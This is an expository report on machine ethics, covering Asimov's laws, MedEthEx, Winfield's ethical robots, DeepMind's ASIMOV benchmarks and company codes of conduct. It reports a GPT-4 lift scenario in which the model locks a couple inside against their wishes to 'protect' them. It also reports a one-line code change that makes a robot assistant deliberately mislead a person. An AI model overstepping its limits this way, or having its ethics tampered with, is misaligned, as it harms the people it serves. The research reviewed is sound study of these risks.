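# Whether a robot ethics can be made viable

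## What a robot ethics is and what it would have to achieve

Robot ethics is the part of applied ethics that deals with robots, which here means any machines that choose some of their actions without a person specifying each one. A robot may have a body, as a driverless car does, or consist only of software. Robot ethics covers several subjects, and this report is about an ethics for the robot itself to follow when it decides what to do, which many writers call machine ethics.

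A viable robot ethics would be more than a list of orders from the machine's makers. Such orders are prescriptions, meaning instructions to do or avoid something, without the reasons that would show when they stop applying. Suppose a hospital orders a delivery robot never to open a certain fire door because the alarm wakes the patients. A robot that has only the instruction will keep the door shut during a fire, but one that also has the reason can weigh the patients' sleep against the danger to the people behind the door. Facts like these, which count morally for or against an action, are moral reasons. Other examples are that an act would cause pain or break a promise.

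Philosophers and engineers hold roughly four views on the question. Some think makers can give machines sound moral principles. Others think ethics should bind only the people behind the machine. A third group thinks machines cannot be moral agents at all, and a fourth thinks a machine needs only to recognise moral reasons and act on them.

### Which ethics, and which machines

*What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?* (Asaro, 2006) distinguishes three meanings of "ethics in robotics": the ethical systems built into robots, the ethics of the people who design and use robots, and the ethics of how people treat robots. One of Peter Asaro's examples, a robot that dispenses drugs in a hospital, can illustrate all three. The ethics built into it includes its policy for sharing out a drug in short supply. The ethics of designers and users concerns whether the manufacturer and the hospital act well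 in building and using it. The ethics of treatment concerns what, if anything, nurses and patients owe the robot. Asaro wanted a single framework for all three, with legal responsibility as its starting point. The subject here is the ethics built into the robot, but this still involves its designers because, as Asaro pointed out, they choose the ethical system and remain responsible for the learning method if the robot learns its ethics.

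A machine can have moral effects without having an ethics in this sense. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor distinguished four cases. An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions have good or bad consequences for people, intended or not. The robotic jockeys that ride racing camels in Qatar count, because they reduce the exploitation of children as riders. An implicit ethical agent has moral considerations, usually about safety or security, built into its design, such as a cash machine that must pay out the right sum. An explicit ethical agent represents moral considerations and uses them to work out what to do, even when principles conflict. Moor imagined one that distributes aid after a hurricane and has to decide whom to help first. A full ethical agent also makes moral judgements, but has consciousness, free will and intentionality (thoughts that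 are about something) as well. The standard example is a normal adult human, whom others can fairly praise for acting rightly or blame for acting wrongly.

Moor took explicit agents as the target, meaning machines that would act from ethics and not merely in accordance with it. Full agents might never exist as machines, so a field that waited for them might have nothing to study. Implicit agents are everywhere, but a field that stopped at them would be "content with too little". A cash machine, for example, acts in accordance with honesty, but it has no representation of honesty and cannot work out what honesty requires when a thief uses a stolen card with the right code.

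The boundary between implicit and explicit agents is less sharp than this suggests. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, an earlier version of the essay, Moor (2007) granted that the two may sometimes differ only in degree. He also required an explicit agent to have general principles "or at least act as if it had" them, a qualification missing from the corresponding sentence in 2009. The qualification matters because moral performance, which is giving morally acceptable outputs, differs from moral competence, which is giving them because of the considerations that make them acceptable. A machine that acts as if it had principles has shown performance, but it may or may not have competence.

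The roboticist Alan Winfield wrote in *How ethical is your ethical robot* that engineers were only just beginning to move to explicit ethical agents, and that a "huge gulf" lay between those and full ones. Vincent Müller, a philosopher of AI, raised a more basic worry in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), where he wrote that it is not clear that "machine ethics" names a consistent notion. Weak versions credit a machine with "having an ethics" on grounds that would not normally be enough, since the machine need not reflect or, on some versions, even act. Strong versions require artificial moral agents in a substantial sense, and there may currently be none. The same passage appears in his 2020 entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. His 2026 revision of that entry, *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, drops that wording but keeps the division. It equates machine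 ethics in the thin sense with the ethics of design, and says that the demanding sense leads back to the debate about moral agency.

Of the agents in Moor's classification, impact agents and implicit agents belong at the weak end. A safe cash machine is a good thing, but any ethics involved belongs to its designers. Full agents belong at the strong end. The doubt is therefore about explicit agents, which would weigh moral considerations without having to be conscious or free. Müller describes this category without arguing that it is trivial or empty. That leaves room for a middle notion of machine ethics, but it does not show that any machine fits it, and in 2009 Moor still called explicit ethical robots futuristic.

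### Asimov's laws as a set of orders

The best-known ethics for robots comes from fiction. The writer Isaac Asimov worked out his Three Laws of Robotics in 1940 with the editor John W. Campbell and first published them in the story "Runaround" in 1942. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders, unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect its own existence, unless that conflicts with either of the first two.

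Moor counts Asimov's robots as explicit ethical agents because they consult the laws before they act. But the laws are commands, ranked to settle which one takes priority. They include no account of why a robot should obey people or what makes an injury bad. In *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (1993), the information-systems consultant Roger Clarke read the stories as a long thought experiment about whether such rules could control a real machine. He noted that the laws' ambiguity was useful to Asimov, who needed conflicts for his plots.

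For decades nobody could build the laws into a robot and test them. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, recall that roboticists in 2009 thought this impossible because the laws "are in English". Language models removed that obstacle. A language model is an AI system that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Training adjusts a huge number of numerical settings until the predictions are good, and further training on examples and ratings makes the system answer questions and follow instructions. The model becomes an agent when a program carries out actions that the model chooses. The program describes the available actions, such as searching the web, running code or moving a robot's arm. The model writes out the action to take, the program carries it out and adds the result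 to the text, and the model continues from there until the task ends. Sermanet and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, report that engineers are already giving such models control of robots that can touch people and things.

Anyone can now give a machine Asimov's laws by typing them at the start of its instructions. *Emergent Alignment* (2026) does this with the laws word for word, in one prompt that orders a model to comply with them and another that has a model grade answers by them. Laws given this way influence the output as any other text in the instructions does, but they are not programmed in. Matthew Brophy (2025) stresses in *Black Box Deployed* that language models reproduce patterns from data and do not follow rules in any robust sense.

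Sermanet and colleagues measured how much written rules affect a model's judgments. They gave models short scenes based on hospital injury reports, each with an instruction (for example, to slice carrots on a mandoline without the guard), and compared the models' verdicts on these instructions with people's. With Asimov's laws in the prompt, the verdicts of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro matched people's 87.6% of the time, compared with 89.7% without any rules. For OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, the figures were 92.0% with the laws and 90.6% without. A difference of a point or two means little, because the validation set held only 319 instructions and the wording of the question changed when the rules were added. Both models are also now several generations old. They had probably already learned in training most of what the three laws could add about kitchen accidents.

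Conflicting orders are harder to handle than everyday hazards. Asaro begins with a robot that receives opposite orders from two people. The Second Law requires it to obey both. Ranking the laws does not help, because the ranking settles conflicts between laws, and this conflict is within one law. Asaro considers several tie-breakers: the robot might obey its owner, the more powerful person, the one it likes better, the one whose request suits its own interests, or the one making the more ethical request. If its maker added the order "obey the owner", the robot would help its owner rob a stranger, so long as robbery did not count as harm. To pick the more ethical request, the robot would have to compare the two morally, and the Second Law provides no way to do that.

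Much in the First Law is open to interpretation, including whether robbery counts as harm. Clarke discusses a mind-reading robot in Asimov's fiction that treats hurt feelings as injuries and therefore tells people what they want to hear instead of the truth. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) reports a comparable result from a real model. The researchers put GPT-4 in charge of an imaginary lift under the Three Laws and described a city in lockdown because of a deadly virus. In the scenario, a couple who seemed unaware of the lockdown stepped in and insisted on going to the lobby. The model locked them in the lift to keep them safe. When the researchers added that some time had passed, it eventually let the couple out, on the ground that further confinement risked doing more harm than good.

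The dialogue shows that the text of the law left the outcome open, since confinement can be read as a harm or as a protection, but one dialogue cannot show how often models behave like this. Borrowing a remedy from the courts, he and his colleagues rewrote ambiguous rules and prescribed methods of interpretation. They tested both measures on 5,000 scenarios drawn from a collection of real chatbot conversations, and each made a panel of interpreters agree more often about whether a response broke a rule. Consistency is useful in a machine that many people use, but the method does not by itself produce good interpretations, because interpreters can agree on a bad one.

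Even when a law's wording is clear, a robot that follows it literally can do the wrong thing. Moor pointed out that the First Law, applied thoroughly, might require robots to roam the world preventing harm to people, since a robot that stayed at its work would be allowing harm through inaction. A robot assistant might also interfere with many of its employer's plans, because plans usually carry some risk. The same law can also lead a robot to do too little. In an example from Sermanet and colleagues, a robot declines to perform life-saving surgery because surgery injures the patient.

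The natural repair is to add exceptions, a process Sermanet and colleagues automated. A language model invents a situation in which a rule gives the wrong result, drafts an amendment to cover it, and repeats the process until it finds no more such situations. In the surgery case, the amendment lets the robot minimise harm where it cannot avoid it. Agreement with human verdicts rose from 68.7% to 80.6% for one machine-written set of 32 rules after five rounds of amendment, but fell from 75.1% to 67.7% for Asimov's laws after ten. (These figures average ordinary tests with tests in which the researchers instructed the model to swap good and bad.) Sermanet and colleagues conclude that no set of rules is perfect, because some cases will always lie outside it, and that rules have to work together with common sense. *Discerning What Matters* (2025), a study of moral competence in language models,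 likewise holds that rules written in advance cannot anticipate every ethical consideration. A surgeon knows why injuries are bad, which the First Law does not state, and so can see that a ban on injury is not meant to rule out the operation.

### Four conditions for a viable robot ethics

The failures of the Three Laws indicate four conditions that a better robot ethics would have to meet. This report compiles the list from conditions found separately in the literature.

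A robot must be able to act defensibly among people who disagree. Two people who give it opposite orders may want different things, but they may also hold different moral views. If they do, telling the robot to follow the more ethical request leaves it to settle the dispute. Asaro's drug dispenser would face this problem in an epidemic, when it could serve patients in order of arrival or in order of need. He observes that reasonable people often disagree about how to distribute such goods fairly, and that a robot which follows an established policy enforces a particular morality. The robot needs some policy, so it can't be expected to win everyone's approval, but people who would have decided otherwise should have good grounds to accept its decision as fair.

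It must also give reasons that others can check. The couple in the lift could see that the doors stayed shut, but not which reading of "harm" had kept them shut. Moor thought that a robot's justifications would be the most credible test of its competence, because people disagree about ethics and a comparison with human verdicts is therefore less conclusive. Others need to check whether the stated reason is a good one and whether it played a part in producing the decision. An explanation that passes the second check is called faithful. Brophy asks only that people can understand the reasons and find them morally sound, even if the model composes them after the event. He calls this standard "sound confabulation". It may be enough for judging a single act, but it is a poor basis for predicting the next one, since a reason that played no part in the first decision need not play any part in the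 second.

A defender of robot ethics must also answer the objection that robots are not full moral agents. Nobody raises it against a cash machine, because people expect only that it work. The surgery case, however, requires a machine that judges when a rule has stopped applying, and people ordinarily expect such judgement from someone they can hold to account. Müller's empty set is therefore a threat here. The defender can try to show that machines are, or could become, full moral agents, or can argue, with Moor, that robot ethics can go ahead without settling the question. Much of the literature leaves the question open by using "artificial moral agents" to mean machines whose designers intend them to make moral decisions and act on them.

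Finally, the machine's judgements must govern what it does. A cash machine cannot easily bypass its safeguard, because the balance check is part of the mechanism that pays out. A system that interprets and weighs considerations can reach a verdict and then do something else. *Artificial Persons* (2026) credits the leading language models with considerable normative competence, meaning a capacity to form judgements and constrain actions in light of moral norms, but it also cites evidence that the reasoning a model writes out does not always cause the action it selects. Some designers try to build in the connection between judgement and action. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes agents that derive obligations from morally relevant facts using rules that allow for exceptions, rank the obligations when they cannot fulfil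 them all, and then keep their behaviour in line with the result.

Brophy proposes a longer list, with ten criteria for language models in morally significant roles. Some overlap with the list above. "Metaethical awareness" includes respect for the plurality of moral views, and "partial transparency" concerns the reasons a system can offer. He sets aside the question of agency by assuming that these systems have none. He also asks for corrigibility (openness to correction) and resilience against attack. Both matter a great deal when deciding whether to deploy a machine, but a machine with no ethics could have them.

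## The case for giving machines moral principles

People can give machines moral principles without having a complete moral theory. Most machines work in a narrow field, such as reminding patients to take their medicine, where only a few moral considerations come up and specialists agree about most cases. People can write the principles for such a field or have a program learn them from cases that specialists have judged. They can then test the principles on further cases, correct them where they give the wrong answer, and read them to find out why the machine acted as it did. A principle also covers situations that its authors did not foresee, and a machine can apply it without favouritism.

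Researchers have built, or designed in detail, many machines with moral principles. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, counted 48 in 49 papers. Some start from a moral theory, some learn from examples, and some do both. The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson combined theory and examples in a medical program, and published enough detail for readers to redo its calculations.

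### Duties as numbers

Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, began with a program called Jeremy. It followed hedonistic act utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one likely to produce the most net pleasure, counting everyone equally. For each person affected, the user estimates how pleasant the result would be, from –2 to 2, and how likely it is (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). The program multiplies the two numbers for each person and adds up the products. An action that is very likely to please one person somewhat and somewhat likely to displease another greatly scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.5 × (–2) = –0.2. A machine does this arithmetic at least as well as a person, but the theory can permit killing one person to save five. Most ethicists reject that, so the team looked for a theory with more than one principle.

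The team that later built MedEthEx turned to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people have several prima facie duties, each of which a person should fulfil unless a stronger duty overrides it. Ross listed seven: keeping promises, making amends, returning favours, treating people as they deserve, doing good, avoiding harm and improving oneself. The list fits ordinary moral thinking well, but Ross offers only intuition for choosing between duties that conflict. The team objected that people could then justify whatever they felt like doing by declaring the convenient duty the most important. With MedEthEx, their next program, they tried to supply the missing procedure for one kind of conflict.

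In that conflict, a health worker has recommended a treatment and a competent adult patient has refused it. The worker can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind, but cannot force the treatment. Three duties bear on the choice. Nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and beneficence (doing good) come from Ross, and respect for autonomy comes from a standard textbook, *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. A patient's decision is fully autonomous if the patient understands the situation and is free enough from outside pressure and inner obstacles such as pain or irrational fear.

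Each option gets a score for each duty, from +2 if it satisfies the duty as far as possible to –2 if it seriously violates it. For nonmaleficence, –2 means the option will probably lead to severe and preventable harm, and +2 means it will probably prevent such harm. For autonomy, trying again always scores –1, while accepting the refusal scores +2 if the worker believes the refusal is fully autonomous and +1 if not.

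The team trained the program on four cases. A patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, because his long-standing religious beliefs forbid medication. Another refuses a drug that could only ease the symptoms of a passing virus, because he has heard false rumours that it is unsafe. A man with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more relatively pain-free months, because he has convinced himself that he doesn't have cancer. The last patient has a large benign growth on his face that has damaged his career and social life. He refuses simple surgery, and his doctor believes this is because he is depressed. The team took the right answers from a book by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from its own ethicist.

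| Refusal | Option | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | Try again | +2 | +2 | –1 |
| | Accept (right answer) | –2 | –2 | +2 |
| Drug for virus symptoms | Try again | 0 | +1 | –1 |
| | Accept (right answer) | 0 | –1 | +1 |
| Chemotherapy | Try again (right answer) | +1 | +1 | –1 |
| | Accept | –1 | –1 | +1 |
| Facial surgery | Try again (right answer) | 0 | +2 | –1 |
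| | Accept | 0 | –2 | +1 |

The program compares two options by subtracting one's score from the other's on each duty. For the man who refuses the antibiotic, accepting his refusal differs from trying again to persuade him by –2 – 2 = –4 on nonmaleficence, another –4 on beneficence, and 2 – (–1) = +3 on autonomy. The sum is –5, so a program that only added up the duties would try again, contrary to the ethicists' verdict.

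Giving autonomy more weight does not solve the problem. Let *h*, *b* and *a* be the weights of nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy. The program accepts the refusal of the antibiotic only if 3*a* exceeds 4*h* + 4*b*, so *h* + *b* must be less than three quarters of *a*. It challenges the refusal of chemotherapy only if 2*h* + 2*b* exceeds 2*a*, so *h* + *b* must be more than *a*. No positive weights satisfy both conditions. Anderson and colleagues remark only that linear weights cannot express how the duties relate, and their published values confirm this.

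They therefore used inductive logic programming, a technique in which a program searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples. The program received each case as an example of one option being preferable to the other, and the same case with the options swapped as an example of the opposite. It looked for the least specific conditions that covered every correct example and no incorrect one. According to the result, one option is preferable to another if at least one of these conditions holds:

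- Autonomy favours it by 3 or more, whatever the other duties favour.
- Nonmaleficence favours it by 1 or more, and autonomy counts against it by no more than 2.
- Beneficence favours it by 3 or more, and autonomy counts against it by no more than 2.
- Nonmaleficence and autonomy each count against it by no more than 1, and beneficence by no more than 3.

In the antibiotic case, accepting the refusal has the differences –4, –4 and +3. It meets the condition that autonomy favour it by 3, so it is preferable to trying again. The program also checks whether trying again is preferable to accepting. Trying again has the differences +4, +4 and –3, and it fails every condition because none allows a loss of 3 on autonomy. The program's output is to accept the refusal, although the patient will probably die.

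The team combined the four conditions into a single principle, that a health worker should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either violate nonmaleficence to any degree or severely violate beneficence.

### What four judgments can teach

The dilemma has 18 possible cases, which combine three levels of harm at stake, three levels of benefit, and whether the refusal is fully autonomous. The learned principle resolves all of them. It requires accepting all nine fully autonomous refusals. Of the other nine, it requires accepting the two where no harm and at most a modest benefit are at stake, and challenging the other seven.

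Twelve of the 14 cases outside the training set follow from the four judgments by simple comparison. If the worker should respect a fully autonomous refusal that will lead to the patient's death, the worker must also respect one where less is at stake. If the worker should challenge the man who denies that he has cancer, the worker should also challenge a similar refusal by a patient with more to lose. This improves on a list of orders because a few considered judgments settle many cases that nobody had to judge separately.

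The remaining two are refusals that are not fully autonomous and that risk slight or severe harm without depriving the patient of any further benefit. The principle has the worker challenge both, but no training case has only harm at stake. The training cases would fit equally well with a principle that added the level of harm to the level of benefit and required a total of two. Under that principle, the two duties would count the same, and a slight harm alone would not justify a challenge. Anderson and colleagues take their result to support Ross's view that avoiding harm carries more weight than doing good, but the four verdicts alone do not establish this. Part of the support comes from the way the program fills gaps. The team notes that other sets of conditions could cover the same cases, that this version prefers conditions mentioning few duties, and that the program presumes an answer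 until someone supplies a case against it. An ethicist who disagreed about slight harms could enter such a case, and the program would revise the principle.

MedEthEx only gave advice. The Andersons later put a learned principle into Nao, a small humanoid robot, to govern when it reminds patients to take their medicine. *Robot Be Good*, published in Scientific American in 2010, describes the result. A doctor or other overseer enters the time of the dose, the greatest harm that missing it could do, the greatest good that taking it could do, and how long each would take to develop or disappear. From this the robot calculates how far each of the three duties is satisfied or violated as time passes. It reminds the patient when its principle ranks a reminder above silence, and emails the overseer only once the patient could suffer harm or lose a considerable benefit.

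Under the principle as the article states it, a health care robot should challenge a patient whenever not doing so would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare. This wording omits the earlier condition that the patient's refusal not be fully autonomous, which reverses the 2006 verdict on the man with religious objections. The change is understandable because the robot receives no information about why a patient refuses. Anyone can spot the change by comparing the two sentences, and the Andersons claim this as an advantage of explicit principles. People can also ask for the principle when they want a justification for the robot's behavior.

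### A robot that tests its actions in advance

In both of the Andersons' systems, people supply the estimates of harm and benefit. A robot that moves among people has to make some of those estimates itself, and quickly. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) built a robot that simulates the results of its possible actions before it acts.

In one imagined case, a robot and a person are both heading for a hole in the ground. A simulation rates the outcome for each from 0 for safe to 10 for fatal. If the robot stands still or turns left, it scores 0 and the person, who falls in, scores 10. If it goes straight ahead, both fall in and score 10. If it moves right, it bumps into the person at low speed and both score 4. The robot's rule is to choose the action least dangerous for the person, and to consider its own safety only when all its actions leave the person equally safe.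 Here it must choose the collision. The rule resembles Asimov's First Law, except that the robot may cause a small injury to prevent a large one.

The researchers used two small wheeled robots called e-pucks, one as the ethical robot and the other in place of the person. The hole was a 60 by 60 centimetre square that existed only in software. The researchers gave the ethical robot its location, but the other robot could not detect it. Every half second, a laptop simulated the next ten seconds for each of about 30 possible moves. On its own, the ethical robot always steered around the hole. In every run where the second robot headed for the hole, the ethical robot left its path, drove close enough to make the other one swerve, and then continued to its goal.

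The team then added a third robot, so that two stood in for people in danger at the same time. Winfield (2014) reports in a blog post that, over 33 runs, the ethical robot rescued one of the two in 16 runs and both in three. In the other 14 it rescued neither, although it had time to save one. Videos showed that it set off towards one robot, then turned almost at once towards the other, which left too little time to reach either. Its rule gave no reason to prefer one of two equal dangers, and its simulation re-evaluated the choice twice a second. It succeeded largely by chance, when small differences in starting position or timing led it to detect one danger first.

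Winfield's group had deliberately left out a rule for breaking ties, partly because they thought ethicists, not engineers, should choose it. In *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), an interview with both Andersons, Michael Anderson suggests letting the machine pick either option when time runs out if the duties are that closely matched. Winfield's robot would also have to keep to its choice, since it lost time by changing course. A programmer could easily add both instructions, so the failure is a weak objection to principles in general. But running the robot showed its designers that a principle which gives the right answer in every case with one person can fail completely with two.

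Winfield asked the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper whether the robot was ethical in any sense. She answered that it attends to one kind of moral consideration, the consequences of its actions, but that this falls short of choosing the right action all things considered. Winfield counts the robot as an explicit ethical agent in Moor's sense because it models consequences and applies a rule to them. He concedes that it cannot justify its decisions afterwards, an ability the Andersons thought an explicit principle would provide.

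### The same robot with a minus sign

Winfield's later robots use a separate "Ethical Layer" that engineers can add to a robot's existing controller. The layer, described in *An architecture for ethical robots* (2016), predicts the outcomes of possible actions, compares them with a set of rules, and can block an action or impose one. In four experiments, a humanoid robot with this layer followed a version of Asimov's laws and protected a second robot, which again stood in for a person.

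In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) tried to corrupt an ethical robot. They had two Nao robots play a guessing game with two buttons on the floor, one for a reward and one for a penalty. One robot played a person who had to choose a button without knowing which was which, and the other acted as an assistant that knew. About once a second, the assistant predicted where both players would end up for each of five actions it could take: doing nothing, walking to either button, or pointing at either button.

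Each predicted outcome gets a score, *q*, based on the player's final distance *d*, in metres, from the wrong button: *q* = 1 / (1 + e^(–10(*d* – 0.25))). A player standing on the wrong button scores about 0.08, and a player a metre away scores more than 0.99. The ethical assistant ranks its actions by the player's *q*. When the player walks towards the wrong button, the assistant waves its arms and points to the right one.

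The researchers changed one line of code so that the assistant ranked its actions by its own *q*. It then walked to the winning button itself, whatever the person did. They changed the line again so that it ranked actions by the negative of the person's *q*. The person's losing now scored –0.08 and winning –0.99, so the assistant preferred the outcome in which the person lost. It pointed to the wrong button when the person was heading for the right one, and did nothing when the person was already making a mistake.

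The assistant needs the same knowledge to help a person as to harm them, including the knowledge that people tend to follow its advice. If its ethics is in a separate part, a single line of code determines how it uses that knowledge. This separation lets an inspector find and check the line, but it also lets a dishonest manufacturer or a hacker find and change it. Vanderelst and Winfield considered making robots confirm their ethical rules with a secure server before they run, but thought this would not stop determined people. They concluded that preventing misuse requires law and regulation. Their experiment shows that a robot's ethical principles protect people only while those principles are protected from tampering. It does not show whether building ethics into the whole control system would make a robot harder to corrupt, because they did not test such a robot.

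### Rules drawn from accidents

The Andersons worked with only 18 cases and Winfield with about 30 moves, but a robot in a kitchen or a hospital faces far more situations than anyone could list. Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to extend the method of learning principles from cases to these settings with robot constitutions. A constitution here is a set of written rules given to a language model, which uses them to judge whether an action is acceptable.

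The researchers used models that generate text and images to turn the hospital injury reports, along with pictures of real scenes, into situations that bear on safety. The resulting ASIMOV Benchmark contains about 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions that a robot might receive in them. Models also wrote the rules by generalising from this material, whereas earlier designers had written theirs by hand. The constitutions vary in length because a short general rule covers more situations, while a long specific list gives clearer guidance in those it covers. The automatic amendments described earlier then added exceptions.

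The models agreed with people's verdicts most often, 84.3% of the time, when they used generated constitutions. They agreed less often when they used constitutions written by people or none at all. (The percentages given earlier for kitchen hazards and Asimov's laws come from one part of the benchmark and are not comparable.) The finding supports the view that good principles can come from cases, at a scale no team of ethicists could manage. But the models still differed from people on roughly one verdict in six, and in a hospital some of those differences would matter.

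Sermanet and colleagues value constitutions because people can read and change them, which is also why the Andersons valued their learned principle. But people can learn less about a system's decisions by reading its constitution than by reading the Andersons' principle. In MedEthEx the four conditions are the whole decision procedure, so a reader can work out any answer by hand. How a language model applies its constitution depends on everything else it has learned, so two models with the same rules can reach different verdicts. Michael Anderson raised a similar doubt in *Towards Moral Machines*. He found it hard to see how anyone could guarantee the ethical behaviour of systems trained by deep learning, the technique behind language models, because they arise from data that nobody has vetted and work in ways that nobody can inspect.

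Google DeepMind's later work focuses less on written rules and more on what the model knows and does. *ASIMOV Benchmarkv2*, by Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, tests models' grasp of common-sense facts about physical safety, such as that a box may be too heavy to lift or that nobody should hand hot coffee to a child. It draws on accounts of real injuries and adds the robot's own operating limits. In 2026 the company released a further version, the ASIMOV-Agentic Benchmark, with its Gemini Robotics 2 models, SiliconANGLE reported. According to the news site Forkast, it measures whether a model refuses to order unsafe actions and whether it asks a person to step in when it is uncertain. MedEthEx could not defer to a person in this way, since it gave an answer for all 18 cases, including the two on which it had no evidence.

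Google DeepMind combines the model's judgement with other safeguards. *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the company's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. Semantic safety, which the ASIMOV benchmarks measure, is one slice, and physical and operational safeguards are others. Under this approach, a constitution does not have to be perfect, because other measures should stop some of the errors it lets through.

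### Codes that rank instructions

Companies that sell language models have also written codes for them, and OpenAI's again uses ranking. Its Model Spec, a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by their source. In the 2025 versions, OpenAI's most basic rules come first, and nobody can override them. Instructions from developers who build products on the model come second, users' instructions come third, and default guidelines, which developers or users can change, come last. The model should also interpret each instruction in light of its purpose. The ranking settles many of the conflicts that Asimov's Second Law leaves open, because a developer's order outranks a user's. When two orders have the same rank, the later one normally replaces the earlier, which is workable, though the later order is not necessarily the more ethical one.

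Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct ranks aims rather than speakers. It places human control above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026). A model must let people shut it down, and must leave a task unfinished if finishing it would require getting around a rule. Microsoft had not yet trained a model on the draft, so nobody could say how well a model would follow it. The company intended a revised version to guide development from 2027.

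Both codes rank their duties, which Ross's theory does not. Susan Anderson objects in *Towards Moral Machines* that a ranking makes its top duty absolute, whereas any duty can give way to a stronger one in some situation. Her objection applies to a model that leaves an urgent and harmless task undone because of a badly worded rule. The companies reasonably answer that they do not yet trust a model to judge when human control should give way, and that a model that misjudged this could do far more damage than one that stopped too often. But that is an argument for limiting the machine's moral judgement, and a code that follows it is closer to a set of orders than MedEthEx was. Giving priority to human control may be wise for now even if control does not always matter most.

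### The choice of duties, cases and judges

MedEthEx was consistent, readable and correct on every case its makers tried, but they had chosen everything it learned from. They left out justice, the fourth of the textbook's principles, and said they wanted to find out how far bioethicists agreed about it. They picked cases on which they believed a consensus existed, because the program can learn only where experts agree. One of the judges was the project's own ethicist, whose views, the team said, reflected that consensus.

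Choosing the numbers also involves moral judgement. The man with the growth on his face scores 0 for nonmaleficence under both options and +2 for beneficence if the doctor tries again. Someone who regards his depression and isolation as a continuing harm would enter a different number for nonmaleficence. The verdict would stay the same, but the training set would no longer include a case in which benefit alone justified a challenge, so the program could learn a different principle from the same four patients and verdicts.

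Larger collections of cases involve the same kind of choices. Hospital reports describe injuries serious enough for a hospital visit, so they contain a great deal about knives and hot liquids and presumably little about humiliation, broken promises or unfair treatment. Rules drawn from them will be better at preventing burns than unfairness. Scoring the rules on their agreement with human verdicts cannot reveal this gap if the verdicts concern the same kinds of situation.

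Susan Anderson thinks that applied ethicists who know the field should choose the duties and help derive the principles, because they have expertise that others lack. She makes an exception for driverless cars, where she would let the public vote on what a car should do when someone may die. The majority's view would be adopted, probably separately in each society, because people might then accept cars that would save many lives. She finds this consistent with the Andersons' long-held view that machines should not make life-and-death decisions on their own, because the car would be following rules that people had given it, and those people would have to answer for the results.

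## The case that ethics should bind people and not robots

When Susan Anderson proposed a public vote on how driverless cars should behave in a crash, she expected people to answer for the results. Some writers go no further, holding that ethics binds the people who design, sell and use a robot, while the robot itself only has to be safe. They see a robot as a product, like a lift or a lawnmower, which nobody tries to give moral principles. A lawnmower's makers put a guard over the blade, a court can make them pay if the guard was badly designed, and users learn to keep their feet away. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) argue the case at length in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*.

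They also think it harmful to call a machine moral. They quote the computer scientist Noel Sharkey, who called the word a linguistic Trojan horse because it brings in human concepts that have no part in how a computer works. An elderly patient who hears that a care robot is moral may come to believe that it cares about her, which helps sell robots but deceives her. The word can also help a manufacturer after an accident, because people who think the robot made a moral choice may blame the robot. Another computer scientist, Joanna Bryson, would keep robots in the service of people who own them and answer for them, and would deliberately avoid designing them as moral agents. Because her proposal is about design, it could make sense even if machines were capable of moral agency.

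### Responsibility across people and machines

Asaro gave this view a workable account of responsibility, though he did not fully share its conclusion. He treats a robot as part of a socio-technical system that includes the people who design, make, own and use it. Suppose a driverless car obeys every traffic law while carrying a fugitive across a state line. The trip breaks a law, but the car's designers gave it no means of recognising fugitives, and nobody would hold the car responsible. Any responsibility lies with people elsewhere in the system. The driver of an ordinary car carries most of the responsibility, and Asaro argues that designers take it over when they automate the driving.

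A corporation is not a person with a conscience, but courts can already order it to compensate people injured by a badly designed product and to pay punitive damages. The law also recognizes agents who are only partly responsible. Children cannot sign contracts, and adults do not hold them fully to account. Asaro puts moral agency on a scale from tools to adults, with children in between, so courts could treat a more capable robot differently without first deciding whether it had become a person.

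Asaro preferred to start with law because no moral theory is generally accepted, and philosophers may never agree on what moral agency is. Judges disagree too, but courts still have to decide who is responsible, and he thought they mostly do it well. A hospital that wants to know who must pay for a robot's mistake can therefore get an answer without waiting for a theory. Asaro also expected that legal requirements would first compel engineers to build ethical robots.

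These arguments don't rule out giving a robot ethics of its own. Asaro thought that a robot making serious decisions might need to assign values to outcomes or follow principles, at least within a limited task, to do better than dice or a rigid policy. He warned against crediting such a robot with moral agency so early that people could avoid responsibility for what they did through it. Institutions already let officials avoid responsibility by telling a disappointed applicant that they are only following the rules. A robot at the counter would put the applicant one step further from whoever wrote the rules.

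### Whether machines need moral reasoning

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins wanted defenders of machine ethics to show why anyone should build artificial moral agents. By their definition, such agents must reason about more than safety. They counted six reasons in the literature, although they discussed seven, and rejected them all. They called for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills. The philosopher Paul Formosa and the computer scientist Malcolm Ryan answered every point in *Making Moral Machines*. Eight researchers, including Winfield and both Andersons, also replied in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), but they wrote separate answers and often disagree.

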